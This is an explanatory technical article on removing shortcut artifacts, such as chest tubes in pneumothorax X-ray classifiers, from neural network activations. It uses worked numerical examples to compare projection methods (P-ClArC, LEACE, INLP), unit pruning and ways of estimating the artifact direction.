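# Artifact information that survives linear projection or unit pruning

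## What does it mean to remove an artifact from a trained network?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels on a large set of pictures, called the training data. The network can use any regularity that predicts these labels, including an accidental one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites the example of a classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag is an artifact, a feature of the input that goes with the label in the training data but has no bearing on the true answer. Labeling a picture "horse" because it has the tag is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on an artifact and fails when the artifact or the label appears without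 the other.

Removing an artifact from a trained network can mean editing the network so that its answers no longer depend on the artifact, or editing it so that its activations no longer contain any information about the artifact. A simple edit can achieve the first without the second.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. A pneumothorax is a potentially life-threatening collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, also called a chest drain, which is a flexible plastic tube that lets the air out through the chest wall (*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, 2020). The tube appears on an X-ray as two parallel thin white lines (*RadEdit*, 2023). Many pneumothoraces in hospital X-rays therefore have a conspicuous pair of lines next to them.

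Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that another researcher had trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then marked each pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not and scored the two groups separately. They used the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Since 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already diagnosed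 and treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is dangerous.

A gap between groups does not prove a shortcut, because doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which are also easier to see and may account for part of the gap. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to ruling out size as the explanation, because one of its comparisons covers only small pneumothoraces. Simple classifiers on top of large pretrained medical networks mostly did well when a tube was present and no better than guessing when it was absent. The same networks were poor at outlining the pneumothorax in both groups, so it is hard to attribute their success to the disease itself. The effect also varies between networks. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues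 (2026) found only a small gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without, for MedCLIP, a network pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. However, their drain labels for healthy lungs came from an automatic tool, which had missed a drain in three of the five images they checked by eye.

Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on the classifier's purpose. A chest tube is strong evidence that someone has already diagnosed a pneumothorax, but it is an artifact when the classifier is meant to find undiagnosed cases.

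Repairing a trained network is appealing because the obvious alternative is to discard the affected images and train again. CANDID-PTX is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,196 of them show a pneumothorax and that 1,253 of those also show a tube. Discarding these 1,253 images would remove 39 percent of the positive examples.

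### Activations and the artifact direction

A network processes a picture in layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit computes one number from the outputs of the layer before. These numbers are the layer's activations for that picture. In the convolutional networks common in imaging, units are grouped into channels, each of which responds to one pattern at every position in the picture, and researchers often average a channel into one number. A layer with two units turns each picture into a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper with one axis per unit. Real layers work the same way with more axes. The medical networks that He and colleagues studied describe each X-ray with 768 numbers.

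Everything after a given layer depends on the picture only through that layer's activations. Editing them therefore affects every later computation without requiring changes to the earlier layers.

Suppose that pictures with a tube tend to lie on one side of this space and pictures without a tube on the other. The line along which they differ is the artifact direction. Researchers usually estimate it with a concept activation vector (CAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced. One runs examples with and without the concept through the network, records their activations at a chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary that separates the two groups as well as possible. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. Kim and colleagues used stripes as a concept and measured how much they mattered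 to the label "zebra". The same method applies to tubes and watermarks.

As a precaution, Delzer and Bender add that all the examples should come from one class. With CANDID-PTX, one would compare the 1,253 pneumothorax images that show a tube with the 1,943 that do not. Images of healthy lungs should be left out because 88 percent of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of the rest. A boundary fitted on all the images would partly separate sick from healthy, so the CAV would point toward the disease as well as the tube.

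### Projection

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, turned the CAV into a repair. ("Clever Hans" is the field's nickname for a classifier that gets its right answers from the wrong cue.) Their method, Projective Class Artifact Compensation or P-ClArC, inserts one extra step after the chosen layer and needs no further training:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the list of activations for one picture, v is the artifact direction scaled to length 1, z is the mean activation of the artifact-free examples, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the matching entries of v and x and adding the results gives vᵀx, the position of x along v. The first term of the formula removes the part of x that lies along v and keeps everything perpendicular to it. The second term adds the part of z that lies along v. Equivalently, h(x) = x − (vᵀx − vᵀz)v, which moves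 x along v until its position in that direction matches that of z.

Take a layer with two units, an artifact direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and a clean mean z = (2, 1). An X-ray with a tube produces x = (4, 7).

- Its position along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.
- The clean mean sits at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- The point must move back by 6 steps of v, which is (3.6, 4.8), and it lands on (0.4, 2.2).

Suppose the tube contributed exactly those 6 steps, so the same patient without a tube would have produced (0.4, 2.2). The projection doesn't change that point, because its position along the tube direction is already 2. The later layers now receive the same input for both pictures, so they produce the same output. If the next step adds the two numbers, then before the projection it returned 11 with the tube and 2.6 without, and now it returns 2.6 for both.

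The projection moves clean pictures too. A tube-free X-ray at (3, 1.5) has position 3 along v, perhaps because of some harmless variation in anatomy, and the projection shifts it to (2.4, 0.7). Clean pictures would hardly move if all other concepts lay perpendicular to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. Delzer and Bender doubt that it holds when data are scarce or the network mixes its features. They also object that P-ClArC applies one projection to every class, although a feature that misleads for one class may be legitimate evidence for another.

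The layer also matters. Delzer and Bender expect deeper layers to separate recognizable concepts better, though they allow that some concepts are clearer in early layers. Pedersen and colleagues attached small classifiers to 17 points along MedCLIP's image network and concluded that drains affect the network late, around the thirteenth of 16 blocks. Their evidence is indirect, because the classifiers predicted pneumothorax rather than drains, and the split that appeared at that depth was mainly between sick and healthy patients.

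### Pruning

Unit pruning means finding the units that respond to the artifact and switching them off, which doesn't require fitting a direction. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) defines pruning a unit as setting all of its incoming connections to zero. The unit's output is then the same for every image, usually zero.

Pruning a unit is a projection along that unit's axis. If e is the vector of length 1 along the axis, then replacing v with e in the P-ClArC formula and setting z = 0 gives h(x) = (I − eeᵀ)x, which sets one coordinate to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pruning several units does this for several axes at once. Unlike P-ClArC, pruning can only project along the axes of the network's units, and the artifact may not have an axis of its own.

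In the two-unit example, the tube affects both units, adding 3.6 to the first and 4.8 to the second. Pruning the second unit, which responds more strongly to the tube, turns (4, 7) into (4, 0) and the tube-free version (0.4, 2.2) into (0.4, 0). The tube can still be detected from the first unit. Pruning that unit too would remove the remaining information about the tube, but also all the information about the patient. Large layers allow more selective pruning, but the trade-off remains because a single unit seldom represents only one feature. *NeuronTune* (2025), which presents a method for finding units affected by a shortcut, warns that a flagged unit may also represent features other than the misleading one.

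### Encoded and used

The way to check whether a repair worked is to train a fresh probe, a new small classifier, to predict from the repaired activations whether the artifact is present. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random picture with the artifact above a random picture without one. Rerunning the original linear classifier doesn't test the repair, because after projection every picture has the same position along v and therefore gets the same score, which makes that classifier's AUROC 0.5 by construction.

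The probe needs separate data from the repair. He and colleagues, who wanted to hide the presence of a tube as private patient information rather than correct a shortcut, fitted their repair on one group of patients, trained the probes on another and tested on a third. The probe's score also needs a baseline. In CANDID-PTX, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89, because the two so often occur together. A probe that reaches 0.89 on the whole collection may therefore have detected only the disease.

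An artifact is encoded if a probe can detect it in the activations, and used if changing it changes the model's output. Kim and colleagues come close to measuring use by moving the activations slightly along the concept activation vector (CAV) and measuring how fast a class score changes. A direct test would change the artifact in the image itself.

A network can encode an artifact without using it, as an example with two units shows. Suppose the activations are unrepaired and the next layer computes 0.8 times the first unit minus 0.6 times the second. For the X-ray with the tube, this gives 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 7 = −1. For the same patient without the tube, 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2.2 is also −1. The tube doesn't change the output, but a probe could easily distinguish the two X-rays by their positions along v, which are 8 and 2. A successful projection along v prevents later layers from using v, but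 whether the tube is still encoded depends on the information in the other directions. Fixing one coordinate does not by itself produce linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess about the artifact.

A repair can leave part of an artifact in place for several reasons. The direction may be badly estimated, so that the projection removes something else instead of the whole artifact. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) reports such errors in CAVs taken from ordinary linear classifiers. The artifact may also be spread over many directions or units, while the repair changes only a few. It may be encoded nonlinearly, for instance when pictures with a tube surround the others in a ring, so that a curved boundary separates the two groups but a straight line cannot. Or a later layer may compute the artifact again from traces that each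 look harmless where the repair took place.

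## What does a linear projection guarantee, and what does it leave?

Some repairs fail only because the estimate of the artifact direction is poor. We can see what projection can do in principle by assuming the direction is exactly right. The theory of this case comes mostly from research on language models, where the feature to remove is often a person's gender, but the mathematics applies equally to artifacts such as chest tubes.

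### Equal group means

Let Z be 1 for a picture with a tube and 0 for a picture without one. (The lowercase z in the P-ClArC formula is the mean activation of the clean pictures.) A linear predictor of Z multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. A loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Linear guardedness means that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss that many linear probes minimize.

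*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when the two groups have the same mean activations. One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is never smaller than the loss of their average. Replacing each picture's activations with its group's mean therefore can't increase a linear predictor's loss. If the two means are equal, the predictor then gives every picture the same answer, so its loss on the original activations is at least that of this constant guess.

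The other half can start from a logistic classifier whose weights are all zero. Its best guess is p, the share of pictures that show a tube. At that point, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − Z)x] = −Cov(x, Z)

E[·] is the average over pictures, and Cov(x, Z) has one entry per unit, positive if the unit's activation tends to be higher when a tube is present and negative if it tends to be lower. If any entry differs from zero, a small change to that unit's weight lowers the loss, so the classifier beats the constant guess. The covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without a tube, so it is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

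A projection therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if it removes the line along m₁ − m₀. Removing one line is enough for an artifact that is either present or absent, even if hundreds of units respond to it. The P-ClArC formula gives this guarantee when v points along m₁ − m₀, a choice called mean projection.

The guarantee covers a probe's average loss, not its accuracy. For example, an activation could be 1 for 90 percent of the pictures with a tube and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90 percent of the pictures without a tube and 9 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a logistic probe can't use the activation to reduce its average loss. Yet guessing "tube" whenever the activation is positive is right for 90 percent of the pictures, and the activation's AUROC is 0.81. A few extreme values make the means equal, but most pictures with a tube still have a higher activation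 than most pictures without one. Real activations are rarely this lopsided, but a probe's AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the group means match.

### LEACE

Many projections remove the line along m₁ − m₀, and they differ in what else they change. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance that they move:

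r(x) = x − A⁻¹PA(x − μ)

The operations in the formula apply from right to left. Subtracting μ, the mean activation of all pictures, centers the activations. The matrix A then whitens them, rescaling and mixing the units so that the activations vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that lies along the whitened mean difference, A(m₁ − m₀). A⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and subtracting the result from x removes that part from the original activations. If the activations never vary in some direction, A has no inverse, and a pseudoinverse replaces A⁻¹.

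For an artifact that is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [aᵀ(x − μ) / aᵀd] d, with d = m₁ − m₀ and a = Σ⁻¹d

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector a holds, up to scale, the weights of the linear classifier that a least-squares fit would find. LEACE uses that classifier to estimate how much of the tube's effect a picture contains and then subtracts that amount along d.

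Consider a layer with two units. A tube adds 2 to the first unit, and half of the pictures show a tube. The patient's chest size adds the same amount N to both units, where N has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Chest size averages out, so d is (2, 0). The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels chest size and leaves 2 with a tube and 0 without.

A patient with N = 1 produces (3, 1) with a tube and (1, 1) without one. Mean projection sets the first unit to its clean mean and returns (0, 1) for both pictures. LEACE returns (2, 1) for both. The tube can't be detected from either result, but LEACE keeps chest size in both units, while mean projection removes it from the first. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for an orthogonal projection onto the overall mean.

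Both methods move each picture along d, but to different points. Mean projection is orthogonal, so it moves the picture to the nearest point where the position along d has the chosen value. LEACE is generally oblique and moves the picture to where the classifier's score equals its average.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Before LEACE, a common route was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced for text. It repeats three steps:

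1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where its weights contribute nothing to the score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and continue until no classifier beats guessing the most common answer.

For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension. One round is rarely enough, because a classifier's weights point in the direction that best separates the groups, which may not be the direction in which their means differ. In the two-unit example, the first classifier's weights point in the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction replaces each unit's value with the average of the two, so the tube now shifts both units by 1.

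| Repair | Patient with a tube | Same patient without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| LEACE | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| INLP, one round | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After one round, a new linear probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.76 if chest size follows a normal distribution. The second round hides the tube but also removes everything the layer held about the patient.

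INLP also removes more dimensions than necessary in real networks. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, a concept with 18 categories, from the activations of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier still did better than guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded from their experiments that gender in word vectors occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The later theorem suggests that this number partly reflects how INLP works. Removing one direction is enough to equalize two group means, but INLP needs many rounds partly because its classifiers keep choosing other directions.

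### Projections that remove the same line

A projection's kernel is the set of directions it erases, and its range is the set of positions where activations can end up. Mean projection and LEACE have the same kernel, the line along d, but different ranges. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that any two projections with the same kernel lead to the same predictions, whatever their ranges, if one then trains a new linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights) and the loss has a single best solution.

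An invertible linear map connects the activations left by mean projection to those left by LEACE, so a linear classifier that works on one set can work equally well on the other with different weights and a different constant. In the two-unit example, mean projection yields (0, N) and LEACE yields (N + 1, N).

The range matters again when a classifier is trained with regularization. To use chest size with a total weight of 1, a classifier on the mean-projected activations must put the whole weight on the second unit, which gives a squared penalty of 1² = 1. On the LEACE activations it can put 0.5 on each unit, which gives a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The penalty therefore discourages the use of chest size more strongly after mean projection.

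In the other situation, the repair leaves the later layers unchanged, as P-ClArC does. If the next step adds the two units, it returns 1 for the example patient after mean projection and 3 after LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues used this freedom to build SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an earlier version of their paper). It has the same kernel as LEACE, but its range preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. This can help a frozen classifier, but it doesn't change what a retrained, unregularized linear classifier can learn, because that depends only on the kernel. In He and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, retrained linear classifiers had results within 0.003 of each other after SPLINCE and LEACE when the erasers were applied to new patients.

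### Information that a straight line cannot read

Linear guardedness guarantees only that the two groups have equal means. Suppose one activation is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 without a tube and 3 with one. A linear probe is at chance because it has to treat +5 and −5 as opposite evidence, although both values suggest a tube. LEACE does not change this activation, since its covariance with Z is already zero.

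The absolute value of the activation separates the groups well. If the activation is 3S for a random picture with a tube and T for a random picture without one, where S and T are independent and standard normal, the AUROC is the probability that |T| is smaller than 3|S|. The point (S, T) is equally likely to lie at any angle, and |T| is smaller than 3|S| when the point's angle from the S axis is less than arctan 3, about 71.6 degrees out of 90. The AUROC is therefore (2/π) arctan 3, or about 0.80. If the groups were equally large, guessing "tube" whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.57 would be right for about 74 percent of pictures.

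Neural networks can easily compute such a rule. Many use units that pass on positive inputs and return 0 for negative ones. If one such unit receives the activation and another receives its negative, their outputs add up to the activation's absolute value.

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and the same correlations, equal means make the distributions identical, and no probe can tell them apart. Real activations may not meet these conditions. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that training an eraser against one nonlinear probe does not protect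 against other kinds of nonlinear probe.

### Classifiers with more than two answers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) argued that a network's last layer, being linear, could not use an attribute if it received only linearly guarded activations. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) identified a flaw in this argument. The paper studied log-linear classifiers, which compute linear scores and turn them into probabilities, and asked whether a classifier's answers could reveal an attribute that linear probes cannot recover from the activations.

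When a classifier has two possible answers, those answers provably can't reveal more about the attribute than a linear probe could read from the activations. The proof assumes that the attribute has two values and that probes report only two levels of confidence. The classifier's answer depends on whether one linear score exceeds a threshold. A second classifier that guesses the attribute from that answer can only repeat the split or reverse it, so the two together act as a single linear classifier on the activations, and guardedness already limits what such a classifier can recover.

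The argument fails when the classifier has more than two answers, because it then picks the largest of several scores, and the region for each answer can have corners. For example, four clusters of pictures could lie one in each quadrant of a graph centered on 0, with the tube present in the upper right and lower left clusters and absent in the other two. The pictures with the tube and those without it both have their mean at the center, so linear guardedness holds.

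A four-class classifier with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives the point (2, 3) scores of 5, 1, −5 and −1. The first score is the largest, so the classifier correctly predicts the upper right quadrant. The predicted class always matches the point's quadrant, which determines whether there is a tube.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists whenever flat boundaries can divide the activations into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute. They tested this on BERT's activations for short biographies, after a linear method had hidden the gender of the person described. Classifiers with 4 to 8 classes, trained specifically to leak gender, recovered it almost completely. A normal classifier won't necessarily leak as much. When the team trained ordinary two-class classifiers to predict professions, the predictions leaked far less gender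 information than the original activations contained.

In a medical network, the proof for two answers gives some assurance about a final layer that decides only between pneumothorax and no pneumothorax, but it doesn't cover one that chooses among many diagnoses. A projection in the middle of a network guarantees even less, because the layers after it contain many nonlinear units.

### Leakage within a diagnosis

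Linear guardedness is also a statement about all the pictures together. It doesn't rule out that a linear probe can detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Let W be 1 for pneumothorax and 0 for a healthy lung, and let q be the share of pictures with a pneumothorax. The law of total covariance splits the link between the activations and the tube into a part within the diagnoses and a part between them:

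Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(t₁ − t₀)(u₁ − u₀)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the activations and the presence of a tube among healthy and sick patients, t₀ and t₁ are the shares of pictures with a tube in each group, and u₀ and u₁ are the groups' mean activations. The last term arises because the diagnosis affects both the activations and the chance of a tube, so it would be there even if the network had never responded to a tube.

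A projection that achieves linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the diagnoses still differ in their mean activations and tubes are more common in one, the last term is not zero, so the within-diagnosis terms must cancel it. The tube is then still linearly predictable within at least one diagnosis.

The smallest example is a layer with two units, W for the diagnosis (1 for pneumothorax) and Z for the tube (1 if present). Half of the patients have a pneumothorax. Of these, 80 percent have a tube, compared with 20 percent of the healthy patients. The mean activations (W, Z) are (0.8, 1) with a tube and (0.2, 0) without, a difference of (0.6, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves one coordinate, W − 0.6Z.

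| Patient | Share of pictures | Activations (W, Z) | W − 0.6Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 10% | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Healthy, tube | 10% | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| Healthy, no tube | 40% | (0, 0) | 0 |

The mean of the remaining coordinate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2 with a tube and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 without, so linear guardedness holds. But within each diagnosis the tube lowers the coordinate by exactly 0.6, so a probe that is also given the diagnosis detects the tube every time. In the covariance formula, the part within the diagnoses (−0.096) cancels the part between them (+0.096).

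The projection also reverses the tube's effect on a pneumothorax classifier that relies on the remaining coordinate. The same patient will now get a lower score with a tube than without one.

This is why Delzer and Bender's advice to take all the examples from one class matters even with unlimited data. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the mean difference between pictures with and without a tube is (0, 1). Removing that line leaves only W. The tube is then undetectable within each diagnosis, but the overall means with and without a tube still differ because sick patients more often have tubes. He and colleagues proved that if tube and diagnosis are associated, activations that still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each diagnosis. SPLINCE is designed to preserve that signal, so it must leave this kind of leakage.

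Removing the overall mean difference also makes the diagnosis harder to predict. A linear classifier might separate sick from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.90 among pictures with the same tube status. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and tube and diagnosis are as strongly associated as in CANDID-PTX (a gap of 77 percentage points), He and colleagues' formula gives an AUROC of only about 0.62 after the removal for telling a pneumothorax with a tube from a healthy lung without one.

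The leakage doesn't depend on the association alone. A unit's activation might rise with a tube in healthy patients and fall by the same amount in sick ones. If the two groups are the same size and have the same number of tubes, the effects cancel and the overall mean difference is zero, so removing it does nothing. He and colleagues give an extreme example in which the activation is 1 when exactly one of W and Z is 1, and 0 otherwise. If W and Z are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the activation alone carries no information about the tube, even for a nonlinear probe, but the activation and the diagnosis together determine whether there is a tube.

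Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could remain readable among nurses even if it was hidden in a dataset of many professions. They changed INLP so that each round trains its classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. Belrose and colleagues' results on biographies suggest that the problem also affects classifiers' predictions. They measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identifies a person's profession. LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 after they refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations.

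### New pictures

The guarantee applies to the pictures used to fit the eraser. On those pictures, a fresh linear probe trained to its optimum with a logistic loss gives every picture the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so testing it there provides no evidence. On new pictures, the group means differ slightly because the fitted difference includes sampling error.

He and colleagues estimated the size of this error. Let k be the number of units, n the number of pictures used for fitting, and p the share with a tube. In whitened activations, the estimated mean difference has an error with a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)) along each of the k dimensions. The projection removes the estimated direction, so the error in the other k − 1 dimensions remains. The squared distance between the group means on new pictures is then about

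(k − 1) / (np(1 − p))

If the tube's original effect is large compared with the error, the strength of that effect drops out of the formula. A rare artifact leaves more behind than a common one because the mean of a small group is harder to estimate.

For normally distributed activations, the best possible linear score on what remains after projection would have an AUROC of Φ(√((k − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, k is the number of units, n is the number of pictures used for fitting, and p is the share of them that show a tube. In CANDID-PTX, 1,423 of the 19,237 pictures show a tube, so fitting on all of them would give about 0.71 for a network with 768 units. If half of the pictures showed a tube, the value would be about 0.61. At the actual tube rate, reaching 0.55 would take roughly 350,000 pictures. He et al. treat such values as a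 rough upper reference, because a real probe has to find the remaining direction from limited data.

A larger sample doesn't help if the new pictures come from a different population. In the example with activations (W, Z), suppose a second hospital places tubes for other reasons, so that half of its patients have a pneumothorax whether or not they have a tube. The repaired coordinate W − 0.6Z then has a mean of −0.1 with a tube and 0.5 without, and separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75. People usually repair a shortcut so that the classifier will work in places like this second hospital, where the artifact and the disease are not correlated.

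## Does the estimated direction capture the whole artifact?

A projection removes one direction from the activations, and researchers have to estimate that direction from a limited set of pictures. The estimate can be wrong even in the simple case where adding a tube to any picture shifts its activations by the same vector s. In that case, the true artifact direction is the line along s.

### Filters and patterns

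The usual CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this a filter-CAV and argue that it is the wrong vector for a repair, a point that Haufe and colleagues had made about brain imaging in 2014. Like the classifiers in INLP, it partly cancels whatever else disturbs the measurement, so it need not point along the artifact. The alternative is the pattern-CAV:

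h = Cov(x, Z) / Var(Z)

A filter is fitted by predicting the label Z from all the activations x at once, while a pattern is fitted by predicting each unit's activation from the label. For a 0/1 label, the label's variance p(1 − p) cancels the same factor in its covariance with the activations, so the pattern-CAV is m₁ − m₀, the direction that mean projection removes.

Suppose the artifact adds 1 to the first of two units and leaves the second alone, so the true direction is (1, 0). Each unit has independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. X-ray exposure also raises or lowers both units equally, which moves the activations along the diagonal with standard deviation 1. Exposure is unrelated to the artifact, so it averages out of both group means and the pattern-CAV is (1, 0), apart from sampling error. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.67), because subtracting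 part of the second unit cancels some of the exposure and reduces the variance of the score from 0.75 to 0.42. These weights point 34 degrees away from the artifact, and projecting out their direction leaves 55 percent of the length of the artifact's shift. If the independent noise fell to 0.1 and exposure moved the activations in a direction only 10 degrees from the artifact's, the weights would be 77 degrees off.

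Differences in scale between units cause another error. A logistic classifier trained without regularization might arrive at weights of (5, 0.1), where the small second weight comes from chance in the sample. If the first unit's activations were 1,000 times larger, training would instead arrive at (0.005, 0.1), which gives the same predictions. These weights point almost entirely along the second unit, which the artifact doesn't affect. The pattern-CAV's first component grows with the first unit's activations, so it still points along that unit. Pahde and colleagues note that people commonly fit CAVs without rescaling the activations first.

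Filters are better than patterns at detecting whether a particular picture contains the artifact, so LEACE uses a filter, a, alongside the pattern d.

### Measuring the error in real networks

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of CAV on pictures for which they knew the true direction. They inserted a timestamp into 1 percent of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays from one age group in a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds with the FunnyBirds tool. For each picture, they took the difference between the activations with and without the feature as the true direction. They averaged its cosine similarity with the CAV, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

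In VGG16, a convolutional network, the pattern-CAV was closer than the filter to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, but the filter separated the two groups better. The pattern-CAV also held up better with few artifact pictures or with wrong labels. Wrong labels do less harm when the errors are random because they shorten the difference in means without changing its direction. If a random share e of the pictures labeled "artifact" are actually clean, the difference becomes (1 − e)(m₁ − m₀). Errors that aren't random, such as those from a labeling tool that misses only thin tubes, can still change the direction.

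Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) report figures for another convolutional network, ResNet18, in *Reactive Model Correction*. They fitted CAVs either on generated pairs showing the same image with and without the artifact, or on ordinary images from the dataset.

| Artifact | CAV fitted on | Pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box (birds) | Generated pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 |
| Green box (birds) | Dataset images | 0.563 | 0.042 |
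| Light reflection (skin) | Generated pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Light reflection (skin) | Dataset images | 0.469 | 0.328 |

If every picture's shift had a cosine similarity of 0.617 with the CAV, projection would leave √(1 − 0.617²), or 79 percent, of the shift's length. At a similarity of 0.343, it would leave 94 percent. Some of the shift would remain even if the direction were estimated perfectly, because the shift differs from picture to picture and no single direction can match all of them.

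Pahde and colleagues also tested whether a better direction leads to a better repair. They used Dreyer and colleagues' Right Reason ClArC, which trains the network further while penalizing how steeply its output changes along the CAV. This table shows accuracy on skin images after they inserted the timestamp into all of them. The filter is a support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice for CAVs.

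| Network | Uncorrected | Filter-CAV (SVM) | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.02. The pattern's advantage was large for VGG16 and modest elsewhere, and a logistic filter came within 0.02 of the pattern on ResNet50 and the Vision Transformer. For real band-aids in the same skin dataset, the choice of CAV hardly mattered, perhaps because most of these networks relied little on the band-aids. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much of an artifact a projection leaves behind, since this repair retrains the network.

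### When the artifact goes with the diagnosis

The pattern-CAV averages out disturbances only if they are unrelated to the artifact, and the task itself usually is related. Suppose a tube shifts the activations by s and a pneumothorax shifts them by u. Then

m₁ − m₀ = s + gu

where g is the share of pictures with a tube that show a pneumothorax, minus the same share among pictures without a tube. In CANDID-PTX, g is 0.77. If s and u are perpendicular and equally long, the pattern-CAV points 38 degrees away from the tube and toward the disease. If the disease has twice the effect, the angle is 57 degrees.

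Fitting the CAV within one diagnosis, as Delzer and Bender advise, makes g zero, but the estimated tube direction may still include other features that accompany the artifact, such as the larger size of drained pneumothoraces.

A classifier's weights can also have a disease component. In the earlier example with activations (W, Z) for diagnosis and tube, the pattern is (0.6, 1). A least-squares classifier has weights (0, 1) because Z alone predicts the tube perfectly. If both units have independent noise with standard deviation 0.5, the weights become proportional to (0.37, 1) because the diagnosis now helps predict the tube.

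Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that some classifiers trained to detect an unwanted concept use task features even when these don't improve accuracy. They assume a setting favorable to the classifier, in which the task and the concept occupy separate units and the concept's units alone separate its two groups perfectly. The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, such as SVMs, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. These classifiers will also use the task units if those units happen to separate the two groups among the examples nearest to the boundary based only on the concept's units.

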